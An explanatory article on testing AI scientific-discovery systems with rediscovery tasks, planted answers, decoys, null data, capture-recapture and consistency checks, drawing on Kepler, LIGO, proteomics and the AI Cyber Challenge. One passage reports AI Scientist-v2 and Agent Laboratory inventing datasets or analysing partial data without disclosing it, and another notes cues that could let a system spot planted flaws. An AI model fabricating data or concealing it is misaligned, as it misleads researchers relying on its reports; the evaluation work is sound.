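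According to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, the researchers asked the system the question before anyone on the team had shared the findings publicly. After two days, its top suggestion was the hypothesis they had confirmed. Penadés said his only thought was that the system had somehow accessed his computer. CEU UCH, a Spanish university involved in the research, said the system could not have known the result beforehand.

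The researchers did give the system a very strong hint by including their 2023 paper, which reported that these elements steal phage tails, in its background material. When they published it, they thought that a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside cells. The system therefore only had to extend the published tail-stealing mechanism to a wider range of phages. This may have been easier because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held the researchers back.

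Penadés accepted that everything the system needed was already published, but said it was in different pieces that the system had put together. This is a reasonable defence, since a lot of good science connects published results. But it supports a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. The withheld part was the last step, and the comparison between two days and ten years is misleading because the ten years included the experiments. The researchers noted that they would still have needed those experiments if they had used the AI from the start.

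A few more runs would have made the test more informative. The hint would matter much less if the system had given the same answer without the 2023 paper. If an ordinary language model had given the same answer with the paper, the co-scientist's elaborate procedure would deserve little of the credit. Even with these runs, the test would cover only one question, chosen by people who knew it had a striking answer.

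### Models trained only on old text

The proposed Einstein Test would remove much more knowledge. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough, such as special relativity, and collect everything that scientists knew before it. They would check that the AI system had not learned from anything later, and describe the problems of the time without pointing to the clues that later proved crucial. The system could ask for experimental results, and the experts would supply any that the science of the period could have produced. To pass, the system would have to reach a theory equivalent to the historical one or better. The proposal does not specify how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce.

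Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a version of this test with a training-data cut-off of 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) notes that a project called Machina Mirabilis recently attempted such a test. It argues that if AI systems can rediscover old theories but not produce comparable new ones, the remaining theories may be too complex or impossible to test. The same pattern would appear if the old theories had leaked into the training data, so this inference depends on keeping them out.

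Training data free of later text are hard to get. The standard version of GPT-1900, a language model trained on old books and newspapers, includes some text from after 1900. Its developer trained a separate version without that text, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes checking for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after a model's cut-off suggest that later text got in. The historical models generally passed, but the paper warns that passing doesn't rule out leakage. For instance, a modern account of an old event could bring in hindsight without mentioning anything recent.

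Further training can also give the answer away. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained to explain why 19th-century physics fails to account for radioactive decay, the photoelectric effect and the radiation from hot objects. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations and did not know that these three would be so important. A later cut-off date can also leave less to discover. *GPT-1905* has a cut-off just before special relativity, so its training period includes Lorentz's theory of the electron. Lorentz had already worked out much of the mathematics that Einstein reinterpreted.

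These models are also weak. GPT-1900 scored 23.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, so it did no better than guessing. Some of the questions involve later science, but a model at this level might fail to find relativity because it can't reason well about anything. A tester should therefore include a positive control, such as an easier discovery from the same period. Larger models may help. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes one by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford with 13 billion parameters, about four times as many as GPT-1900. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

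### Choosing questions that have answers

Rediscovery tests can be cheap to repeat. Wang and colleagues put the total cost of their tasks at $2.21 with Codex and $12.67 with Claude Code. A developer could run them after every change and quickly see whether the system had become worse. Open-ended tests use more resources. The Station study took 50 runs and over 3,400 hours of experiments.

The question given to the agent often reveals part of the discovery. For *Lost in the Middle*, the agent is asked how accuracy depends on the position of the relevant information. The original researchers had to think of asking about position themselves. A high score shows that a system can answer a good question, which is useful, but finding the question may have been the harder part.

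A rediscovery test can also reject valid answers that differ from the published one. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks* points out that if a published result is wrong and the system gets the correct one, the test records a failure. Wang and colleagues looked for plausible alternatives among the claims they had marked wrong. For Claude Code, these made up 10.9% of the wrong claims, or roughly 5% of all its claims, so accepting every one would raise its precision only from about 52% to 57%. Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of Station's research proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and 75% received 1 or 2 out of 5. Both results suggest that valid alternatives are uncommon, although an author may undervalue questions unlike their own. But Penadés said that one of the co-scientist's other suggestions was new to his group, which had begun working on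 it. A strict rediscovery test would have given that suggestion no credit.

The most serious limitation is that every question in the test has something to find, so the test can't measure how often a system reports false discoveries. Suppose 5 out of 100 research questions lead to a real discovery, and a rediscovery test uses only those five. A system that finds three of them scores 60%, whether it would report 0 or 19 false discoveries on the other 95 questions. With 19, only 3 of its 22 reported discoveries would be real. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to include questions with nothing to find.

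## Planting known answers and searching data that contain none

A tester can add items with known answers to the material that a discovery system searches. Some are planted answers, or known positives, such as a molecule with a proven effect. The share of these that the system finds is an estimate of its recall. The tester can also add decoys, which are known negatives, and estimate how often the system reports something false from the share of decoys it nominates. Another method is to have the system search a dataset that contains nothing to find, which rediscovery tests never do. Astronomers, physicists and biochemists developed these methods long before they were applied to AI systems, because they had to search huge amounts of data without knowing how many discoveries it contained.

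### Planted molecules and decoys in the invented search

In the invented antibacterial search, about 500 of the 100,000 molecules are active and the system nominates 1,000. Suppose a partner laboratory has unpublished results for other molecules and supplies 100 that stop the bacterium and 10,000 that do not. The tester mixes them into the library without labels, and the system scores everything. The tester then takes the cut-off score that selects 1,000 of the original molecules and applies it to the added ones.

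The system finds 62 of the 100 planted molecules, so its estimated recall is 62%. It also nominates 70 of the 10,000 decoys, a false-report rate of 0.7%. That sounds excellent, but the library has about 200 inactive molecules for every active one. With 99,500 inactive molecules, the expected number of false nominations is

99,500 × 0.007 ≈ 697.

This leaves about 303 real discoveries among the 1,000 nominations, a precision of about 30%. The tester has estimated this without assaying any of the nominated molecules. The two measurements are also consistent, since 62% of 500 active molecules would be 310.

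The precision is less certain than the recall. With 62 successes in 100, the true recall could plausibly be between 52% and 72%. With 70 false reports in 10,000 decoys, the number of false nominations could be between about 540 and 880, which puts the precision between 12% and 46%. Testing ten times as many decoys, with the same false-report rate, would narrow the range for precision to about 25% to 35%.

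Using untested molecules as decoys would save money, but it would overstate the number of false reports. Although nearly all of these molecules are inactive, about 50 in every 10,000 would be active. A system with a recall of 62% would correctly nominate about 31 of those, and the tester would count all 31 as false reports.

### Injected, inverted and scrambled starlight

NASA's Kepler telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars over four years. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly at regular intervals, but instrument faults and changes in the star can produce similar patterns. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) started with 32,534 repeating dips that Kepler's search software had found. A program called the Robovetter accepted 4,034 of them as planet candidates. To test how reliable it was, the team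 altered the telescope's data in three ways.

| Method | What the team did | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Added simulated planets to the images of 146,294 targets | How many planets the software finds |
| Inversion | Turned each brightness record upside down, so that real dips became rises | How many false alarms it accepts |
| Scrambling | Changed the order of the years, so that real dips no longer recurred regularly | How many false alarms it accepts |

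Inversion and scrambling remove the planets' signals but keep much of the noise. The team had to judge tens of thousands of real and simulated signals in exactly the same way, so it needed an automatic vetting program. Like that program, AI systems can judge large numbers of cases more consistently than human experts can.

The Robovetter accepted 85.2% of the injected planets that the search software had already detected, so this figure excludes the planets that the software missed. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) explains that injection measures the detection and vetting stages separately. If the software detected half of a certain kind of planet and the Robovetter accepted 85% of those, the overall recall would be about 43%.

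The inverted and scrambled data produced 28,735 false alarms, of which the Robovetter accepted 119 (0.4%). Thompson and colleagues used this to estimate the catalogue's reliability, their term for precision with respect to noise. Let E be the share of false alarms that the Robovetter rejects, F the number of real signals it rejected and C the number of candidates it accepted. If the rejected signals are all false alarms and make up a fraction E of the total, there were F/E false alarms. The number that got through is F/E − F, or F(1 − E)/E, and the reliability is therefore

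R = 1 − (F/C) × (1 − E)/E.

For the whole catalogue, F is 28,500, C is 4,034 and E is 99.6%, which gives a reliability of 97%.

The figure is much worse than average for weak signals that repeat less often than every 200 days, a group that matters greatly in the search for planets like Earth. The Robovetter still rejected 98.8% of the false alarms in this group, but only about 37% of the candidates were real signals. There were roughly 52 rejected signals for every candidate, so the 1.2% of false alarms that got through outnumbered the real signals. A tester who reports only an overall false-report rate can easily miss a problem like this.

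The estimate also depends heavily on how the tester makes the null data. For the same group of signals, inversion alone gave a reliability of 24%, and scrambling alone gave 51%. The corresponding rejection rates were 98.5% and 99.1%, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points more than doubled the estimated reliability. Inversion preserves certain image artefacts that recur about once a year, while scrambling breaks up many of them. Thompson and colleagues think the true reliability is probably between the two estimates.

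The team also had to clean the null data by removing signals from stars with known eclipses or planet candidates. An eclipse turned upside down has odd bumps at its edges that don't occur in the real data, and the Robovetter rejects such signals easily. Leaving them in would have made the Robovetter look better than it was.

*Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) points out that the team had used the inverted and scrambled data to tune the Robovetter's thresholds, so those data weren't a fresh test. The team later produced two more scrambled sets, which could serve as one. The null data also contain only some kinds of false alarm. Two stars that eclipse each other can look like a star with a planet, and neither inversion nor scrambling tests for this. The Robovetter accepted 3.9% of a separate list of 2,713 signals that astronomers had certified as false,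 many of them from such pairs. This was almost ten times its acceptance rate on the null data.

### A hidden signal in gravitational-wave data

A gravitational wave, such as one from two merging black holes, slightly changes the lengths of a detector's arms. In 2010 the LIGO observatory had detectors at two sites in the United States, and its partner Virgo had one in Italy. A real wave reaches all three within a few hundredths of a second, but unrelated bursts of noise can also appear in all three that close together by chance.

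To measure how often noise alone produces a match between the two detectors, the analysts shift one detector's record by several seconds and run the search again. A wave could not take that long to travel between the sites, so any match in the shifted data must be an accident. By repeating the search with different shifts, they can use a few months of recording to provide the equivalent of thousands of years of noise.

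On 16 September 2010 the search found a strong signal at both LIGO sites. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, describe how they worked out the odds that it was noise:

1. They tried 100 shifts and found no accidental match as strong. This showed only that such matches occurred less than once in 23 years.
2. They then used every multiple of five seconds over four months of data, which amounted to about 200,000 years of noise. Five matches were at least as strong, or one in 40,000 years.
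3. They had searched six categories of signal, any of which could have produced a false alarm. Multiplying the rate by six gave about one in 7,000 years.
4. The search covered 0.47 years, so the chance of such a false alarm during it was about 0.47/7,000, or 0.007%.

The analysts also checked seismometers, microphones and magnetometers and found no other explanation for the signal. They judged it to be a candidate gravitational wave, then learned that colleagues had planted it by moving the detectors' mirrors.

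All five matches in step 2 involved the planted signal, which had coincided with shifted noise from the other site. When the analysts left out eight seconds around the event, no match was as strong. A real discovery can therefore contaminate the null data made from the same recording. Here it made the estimate more cautious, and Abadie and colleagues kept that estimate.

This blind injection tested the people and procedures as well as the software. The analysts knew that someone might plant a signal, but they had to treat every candidate as possibly real. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier challenge in which the search groups also didn't know how many signals to expect, so they couldn't stop looking after finding the right number.

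One success, however, is very weak evidence of recall. A search that finds the only signal planted in its data could still have a true detection rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. The team measured sensitivity separately by adding large numbers of simulated signals to the data in software.

The search found no real gravitational waves once the team had removed the planted one. But Abadie and colleagues knew from those simulations how far away their search could detect a merger, so they could still calculate an upper limit on how often mergers happen. A tester can use planted answers in the same way when a discovery system finds nothing.

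### Reversed proteins as decoys

To identify the proteins in a sample, biochemists cut them into short pieces called peptides and measure each peptide's spectrum with a mass spectrometer. Software then searches a database for the peptide that best explains each spectrum. It usually finds some match even if the right peptide is missing from the database. According to *False discovery rates in spectral identification* (Jeong, Kim and Bandeira, 2012), these searches produce hundreds of thousands of identifications a day, far too many to check by hand.

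The standard solution is to add a decoy database of the same size. The usual method, according to *Comparison of false-discovery rates of various decoy databases*, is to reverse the sequence of each real protein. A match to a reversed protein is almost certainly wrong. If wrong matches are equally likely to land on real (target) and decoy proteins, the number of decoy matches is also an estimate of the number of wrong matches to targets. So

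false share = decoy matches / target matches.

Suppose that separate searches of the two databases produce 10,000 target matches and 100 decoy matches above a certain score. About 100 of the target matches, or 1%, are wrong. If the biochemists want a lower error rate, they can raise the score threshold and count again. They don't need to scale the decoy count because the two databases are the same size. But in the invented search, the library has 9.95 times as many inactive molecules as there are decoys, so the tester has to multiply the 70 decoy nominations by 9.95.

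The formula changes if the software searches both databases together. *Identification of alternative splice variants in Aspergillus flavus* gives the false share as 2 × decoy matches/(target matches + decoy matches). With the same counts, this is 200/10,100, or about 2%. The share is higher because the combined list includes the 100 decoys as well as about 100 wrong target matches. After the biochemists delete the decoys, about 1% of the remaining matches are wrong, as before.

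The method estimates how many matches are wrong but not which ones. It also assumes that wrong matches land on targets and decoys equally often. A biochemist can check this assumption with sequences from species that should not be in the sample. *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps* calls these entrapment sequences. If the software reports that 1% of matches are wrong but the estimate from entrapment sequences is 4%, the decoys were too easy to reject. Jeong and colleagues found surprisingly little agreement on how to use decoys without bias, even though the method was already standard.

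### Planted flaws in real software

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, applied the same approach to AI systems. In the August 2025 final, seven systems searched real open-source software for security flaws for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the competitors, analysed the results in *SoK*. The scored part of the final contained 63 planted flaws. The organisers based most of them on past flaws but wrote them by hand, so that the systems' language models could not just recall the answers.

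According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws, which is 86% of 63. But Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total as 70, which would make the recall 77%. Finalizing the list of planted items before the test is worthwhile because every recall figure depends on it. The combined figure also doesn't describe any single system, since a flaw counts if at least one of the seven found it.

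The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues counted 25 in a later analysis. These are genuine discoveries, but they can't be used to calculate recall.

The organisers also asked the systems to judge 13 reports of possible flaws, including five decoys that were wrong. Calling every report correct would have scored 8 out of 13, and the two systems that relied on a language model and answered most fully scored 10 and 9. Atlantis, which won the competition, accepted two of the five decoys. Five decoys are far too few to measure this kind of error, because a system that accepts two of them could have a true rate of accepting wrong reports anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

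To find out how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried fuzzing, a conventional method that feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing alone, without any AI, found 34 of the 63 flaws, more than half. The language models did seem to help, since the competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, many of which required inputs with a complicated structure.

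Some systems scored low largely for reasons unrelated to their ability to find flaws. Several crashed or ran out of disk space during the contest, and one stopped contributing after the early rounds. A planted flaw counts as a miss whether the system never examined it or examined it and failed to recognise it, so the tester needs detailed logs to tell the two cases apart.

### Null data for AI scientists

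Null data are especially important for AI systems that run their own analyses. Noise can be mistaken for a discovery when a study relies on a single run and has no explicit null, which is a statement of what the results would look like if the proposed effect did not exist. Ding and colleagues report that studies by AI agents often have both problems.

*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested discoveries in radiation biology that KOSMOS, an AI scientist, had reported without null models. For each claim, the evaluators built a simple null model and checked whether the reported effect was stronger than chance would produce. They concluded that their results showed both promise and pitfalls. In an invented example, a system reports that the activity of one gene predicts how cells respond to radiation, with a correlation of 0.6. The tester repeats the calculation with 1,000 genes picked at random.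 If 200 of them do at least as well, the system's choice of gene means very little, but if only two do, the claim deserves a follow-up.

A tester can also limit how well any honest method can do by building a known level of noise into the task. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gave AI scientist systems machine-learning tasks of this kind, with a reference accuracy of 1 minus the noise level. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a program that has learned the true rule perfectly will agree with only about 80% of them. A reported accuracy of 95% would suggest that the test labels had leaked into training.

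AI Scientist-v2 showed none of the kinds of leakage tested for. But in five runs it analysed only part of the data or made up a new dataset, despite having instructions for loading the full one. Its final paper sometimes did not mention this. Another system, Agent Laboratory, also made up a dataset without disclosing it. A planted effect cannot test a system that never analyses the data containing it, so the tester has to confirm from the logs which files the system used.

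The invented antibacterial search could use null data too. The tester would shuffle the labels "active" and "inactive" among the 2,000 molecules with known results, which destroys any connection between structure and activity. A careful system should report that it can't find a pattern. If it reports a promising chemical rule for most of the shuffled copies, its rule from the real data is worth very little. The tester should run many copies, because even 20 without a false report are consistent with a false-report rate of up to 14%.

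### Estimating what nobody found

Planted answers measure recall on items that the tester already has. Capture–recapture compares two searches to estimate how many unknown items exist. Ecologists use it to count animals such as fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that one search of a library finds 60 real discoveries, a second finds 50, and 20 appear in both. The second search found 20 of the first search's 60, or a third. If it also found a third of everything else, its 50 discoveries are a third of the total, and the total is

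60 × 50/20 = 150.

The two searches found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different items, so about 60 of the estimated 150 remain undiscovered. The overlap of 20 is small enough for chance to affect the estimate, and the true total could plausibly be from about 110 to 185.

Every item on each list must be a confirmed discovery. If 10 items on each list were false, and none of these appeared on both lists, the correct estimate would be 50 × 40/20 = 100, so including the false items would have overstated the total by half.

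A worse problem is that two searches often miss the same things. Suppose the library also contains 150 discoveries of a kind that neither method can detect. Neither list would include them, so the estimate would stay at 150 although the true total is 300. The estimate can also be too high if the methods specialise in different items. If the two searches above had shared only 10 discoveries, the estimate would have been 300.

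The AI Cyber Challenge makes it possible to check the method against a known total. Fuzzing found 34 planted flaws and the seven systems together found 54. Since 22 of the 54 were flaws that fuzzing missed, the overlap was 32. Capture–recapture gives

34 × 54/32 ≈ 57.

Together, the two searches found 56 different flaws, so by this estimate they missed only one. There were actually 63, so they missed seven.

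The two searches weren't independent, because all seven competing systems also used fuzzing. Some of the missed flaws also had features that defeated both approaches. Two required working through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, where the language models made errors. Others sat behind an easily triggered fault that made the program hang, which kept the search from going deeper. A capture–recapture estimate from similar searches is therefore safest to treat as a likely minimum.

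### Planted items that are too easy or too obvious

Recall on planted answers applies to real ones only if the two are equally hard to find. In the invented search, the 100 planted molecules came from a laboratory that had already found them, and discoveries that people have made tend to be easier than those they have missed. Suppose that 80 of the 100 resemble familiar antibiotics, and the system finds 60 of these but only 2 of the other 20. Its recall is then 75% on the familiar kind, 10% on the unfamiliar kind, and 62% overall. But if half of the active molecules in the library are unfamiliar, its recall on the library is the average of 75% and 10%, or about 43%.

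Reporting recall separately for each kind of item helps, as Thompson and colleagues did for planets with different periods and signal strengths. They also injected extra planets of the hardest kinds to get enough data. Neither step helps with kinds that nobody thought to plant. The Kepler catalogue contains none of the confirmed planets that orbit two stars, because their dips are irregular and the search software looks for regular ones. The injected planets all had regular orbits around one star, so the 85.2% figure doesn't reflect this gap.

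A system can also score well by recognising which items the tester planted. Zhang and colleagues note that some flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were artificial back doors labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, which a program could find with a text search. In the challenges that asked systems to examine a recent change to the code, the length of the change was another clue. Every change with a planted flaw was between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while the changes without one ran from 3,200 lines to over a million. A system that had learned this pattern could have used length alone to tell which changes contained a planted flaw. Zhang and colleagues don't report that any system did so, and each system was run on the final's challenges only once. But the pattern would be a serious problem in a benchmark that developers could use repeatedly.

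An unusual identification number, position in the file or style of chemical notation can reveal that a molecule was planted. Before the search, the tester could give an outsider 100 planted and 100 ordinary active molecules in random order, with all the information the system will receive, and ask which are which. Guessing would get about 100 right. A score of 115 or more would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, and would be a good reason to disguise the planted molecules better before using them. The laboratory knows of only 10 ordinary active molecules in its own library, so in practice it would have to use those and a larger number of inactive ones, which it would compare with the decoys.

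## Comparing outputs with one another and with independent systems

Planted answers and decoys work only if somebody already knows the answers to some similar cases. A tester without those answers can still compare a system's outputs with one another. Some pairs of outputs can't both be right, so the tester can detect an error without knowing the correct answers. The tester can also give the same task to a separately built system and look for disagreements.

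### Relations between outputs

For any angle x, sin(180° − x) = sin x. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses this as the standard example of a metamorphic relation, which is a relation that must hold between outputs for related inputs. It can catch errors that the earlier interval check missed, such as the off-by-one program's answer of 0.6820 for sin 42°. For 138°, the same program computes sin 139° and returns 0.6561. The two outputs should be equal, so the tester can tell that the program is faulty without knowing the correct value of either sine.

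The computer scientist T. Y. Chen introduced the method in a 1998 technical report. It has four steps:

1. State a relation that every correct system must satisfy, and the conditions under which it holds.
2. Take an ordinary input and transform it as the relation requires.
3. Run the system on both inputs.
4. Compare the outputs and investigate any violation.

The conditions in the first step matter because a violation may come from an incorrect relation rather than a faulty system. Segura and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points. The shortest path from A to B should be as long as the shortest path from B to A, but on a road map this is only true if there are no one-way streets.

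### Two relations for discovery systems

Suppose a program predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein from the coordinates of their atoms. Rotating the molecule and protein together changes the coordinates but not the distances between atoms, so the predicted strength must stay the same. For example, if one atom of the molecule is at (4, 1, 0) and an atom of the protein is at (1, 5, 0), they are √(3² + 4²) = 5 units apart. A quarter turn moves each point (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z), which puts the atoms at (−1, 4, 0) and (−5, 1, 0), still 5 units apart.

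The tester has to rotate the protein along with the molecule. If only the molecule rotates, the two atoms end up √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 units apart. This changes the fit, so a different prediction may be correct. Many programs use random numbers, so the tester should first run the same input several times. If identical runs differ by 0.3, a difference of 0.2 after the rotation is within normal variation, but a difference of 2 would be a clear violation.

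The second relation concerns causal conclusions. In another invented example, an AI system analyses a table of temperature, acidity and growth, and concludes that acidity controls growth. The tester renames the columns A, B and C and runs the system again. If the conclusion came from the numbers, the system should now report that B controls C. A system based on a language model may instead have relied on what it had read about acidity.

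A language model's answers vary from run to run, so one changed answer doesn't show that the column names affected the result. Suppose the system identifies acidity as the cause in 18 of 20 runs with the original names, but identifies the same column, renamed "column B", in only 9 of 20 runs with neutral names. If the names made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The tester can also swap the labels "temperature" and "acidity". If the system still identifies acidity as the cause, it is relying on the label, because the numbers under that label are now the temperatures.

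This relation only applies if the conclusion should rest on the data alone. A scientist who knows that rain affects crops, and that crops hardly affect rain, is right to use that knowledge but can't apply it once the columns are renamed.

### Testing fluid-flow surrogates

*Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to neural networks that predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder. The networks represent the fluid as a mesh of numbered points. The main tests used six trained versions of one network design.

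| Relation | Result |
|---|---|
| Renumbering the points must not change the flow | Held exactly |
| A mirrored channel must produce a mirrored flow | Failed in all 18 tests |
| The flow must conserve fluid about as well as the reference simulation does | Held in all 162 tests |

The mirror failures show that a surrogate's predictions can be accurate on average and still violate physical symmetries. On ordinary test data, the first network's median error for a single time step was about 2%. But in its first mirror test, two predictions that should have matched had a relative difference of 110%. That figure doesn't apply to normal use, because the test needed a perfectly symmetrical channel, and the one Li and colleagues built had no cylinder. In the ordinary data, the cylinder is slightly off centre, so the predictions shouldn't be expected to have exact mirror symmetry.

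The other two results are less informative than they look. The surrogate was almost certain to pass the renumbering test, because this type of network ignores the order of the points by design. The conservation test could not be strict, because the measurement method found errors even in the reference simulation. The surrogate passed if its error was no more than 50% above the reference's.

Many plausible relations are invalid. Li and colleagues accept one only if it has a physical or software basis, its conditions hold, the outputs remain comparable, and the tolerance is larger than the measurement error. When three language models proposed 25 relations, a panel of other models applied these criteria and kept 4, downgraded 2, deferred 6 and rejected 13. A relation that is valid for one problem may not hold for another. The conservation rule for the cylinder depends on the fluid having constant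 density, but in a second dataset, of air flowing over a wing at high speed, the density varied by a factor of more than two.

To find out which errors the relations could detect, Li and colleagues put ten faults into the software around the first network, one at a time. The relations caught five. Conservation caught two faults at the edges of the channel and one in the scaling of the output. Mirroring caught swapped velocity components and scrambled connections between points. Renumbering caught none. The researchers wrote the faults themselves and made most of them gross, so the catch rate of one half is weak evidence of how well the relations would detect faults that arise naturally.

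### Why a constant wrong answer can pass

One of the missed faults set the vertical velocity to zero everywhere. When Li and colleagues applied it to only some of the points, even 99% of them, the relations always detected it, but they never did when it affected every point. Zeroing some of the points makes the output depend on how the points are numbered, which violates the first relation. When every value is zero, the relations still hold, because renumbering the points changes nothing and the mirror image of zero is zero.

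A sine program that always returns 0 escapes detection in the same way. It satisfies sin(180° − x) = sin x, sin(−x) = −sin x and sin(x + 360°) = sin x, as does a program that returns twice the correct sine. These relations compare the program's outputs only with one another, so they cannot detect an error that affects all the outputs consistently. Likewise, the fluid-flow tests never detected an error when the output was multiplied by any of five constants from 1.1 to 4.

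A tester can catch such faults by adding at least one comparison with something known. Checking that sin 30° = 0.5 exposes both faulty sine programs. In the invented antibacterial search, a predictor that gave every molecule the same score would pass any test based on rotating molecules or reordering the library, but it would fail if the tester also required the 10 known active molecules to score higher, on average, than the 1,990 inactive ones.

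### Consistency tests for systems that outperform their testers

A tester who can't tell whether an answer is correct may still be able to see that two answers conflict. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for such conflicts to test AI systems that are better than any human at their task. For example, if a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

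Chess programs already play far better than people, so Fluri and colleagues tested one, Leela Chess Zero. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating shouldn't change. Across 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another test, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to 0% after its own recommended move.

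Severe failures were rare enough that random testing was inefficient. A search that deliberately modified positions to increase the inconsistency found up to nine times as many severe failures. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Testers of strong discovery systems should therefore expect to search actively for inconsistencies.

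Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on questions about future events. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Telling the model to consider both versions of the question together reduced this to 2.9%. But strong inconsistencies between paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates don't describe current systems. The finding that fixing one kind of inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix the others has held up better.

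A follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), looked at whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate. It measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, a trader can sell the forecaster a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The paper's actual measure uses a market whose prices move as people trade, and it penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss this total by 10 points, as do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the second pair scores more than five times worse.

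Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters on questions that had since been resolved and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some of their ten consistency checks, but other checks gave little information. Part of the correlation may arise because stronger models are better in general. The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular checks. It improved on those checks but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency is therefore a useful measure only if forecasters have not been optimised for it.

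A forecaster can pass most of the ten consistency checks without using any information about the events it forecasts. One that answers 50% to every question passes seven. For instance, its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%. It fails the other three, one of which requires the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A to equal the probability that both happen. The forecaster's first two answers multiply to 25%, but its third is 50%.

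### Pseudo-oracles and the Knight–Leveson experiment

A system that makes the same error consistently can pass every test of its own consistency. A pseudo-oracle, which is an independently built system given the same task, may not make that error, so comparing their answers can reveal it. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right the more often both systems make the same mistake.

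Engineers have used this idea in safety systems. The Airbus A310 ran two programs on different processors to control its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On some Swedish railways, the signals turned red if two programs produced different results. Some engineers went further and proposed checking safety-critical software by running two versions on many cases and assuming that they were right whenever their outputs matched.

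In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a program they trusted.

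Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would produce. In one pair from different universities, the first program failed 936 times in a million and the second 323 times. Independent failures would coincide about 0.3 times (936 × 323/1,000,000). Theirs coincided 323 times, so the second program never failed without the first.

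The shared mistakes came mostly from difficult parts of the problem. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one student checked for only one of these. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Although these four made the same error, it caused more than one program to fail on the same case only eight times. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence suggests, not that they are useless.

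### Coding agents make shared mistakes too

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

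The most common mistake was again geometric. To test one condition, a program must determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The same mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents.

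Majority voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But one very poor program accounted for 56% of failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173 each. Voting works well when only one program is wrong, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

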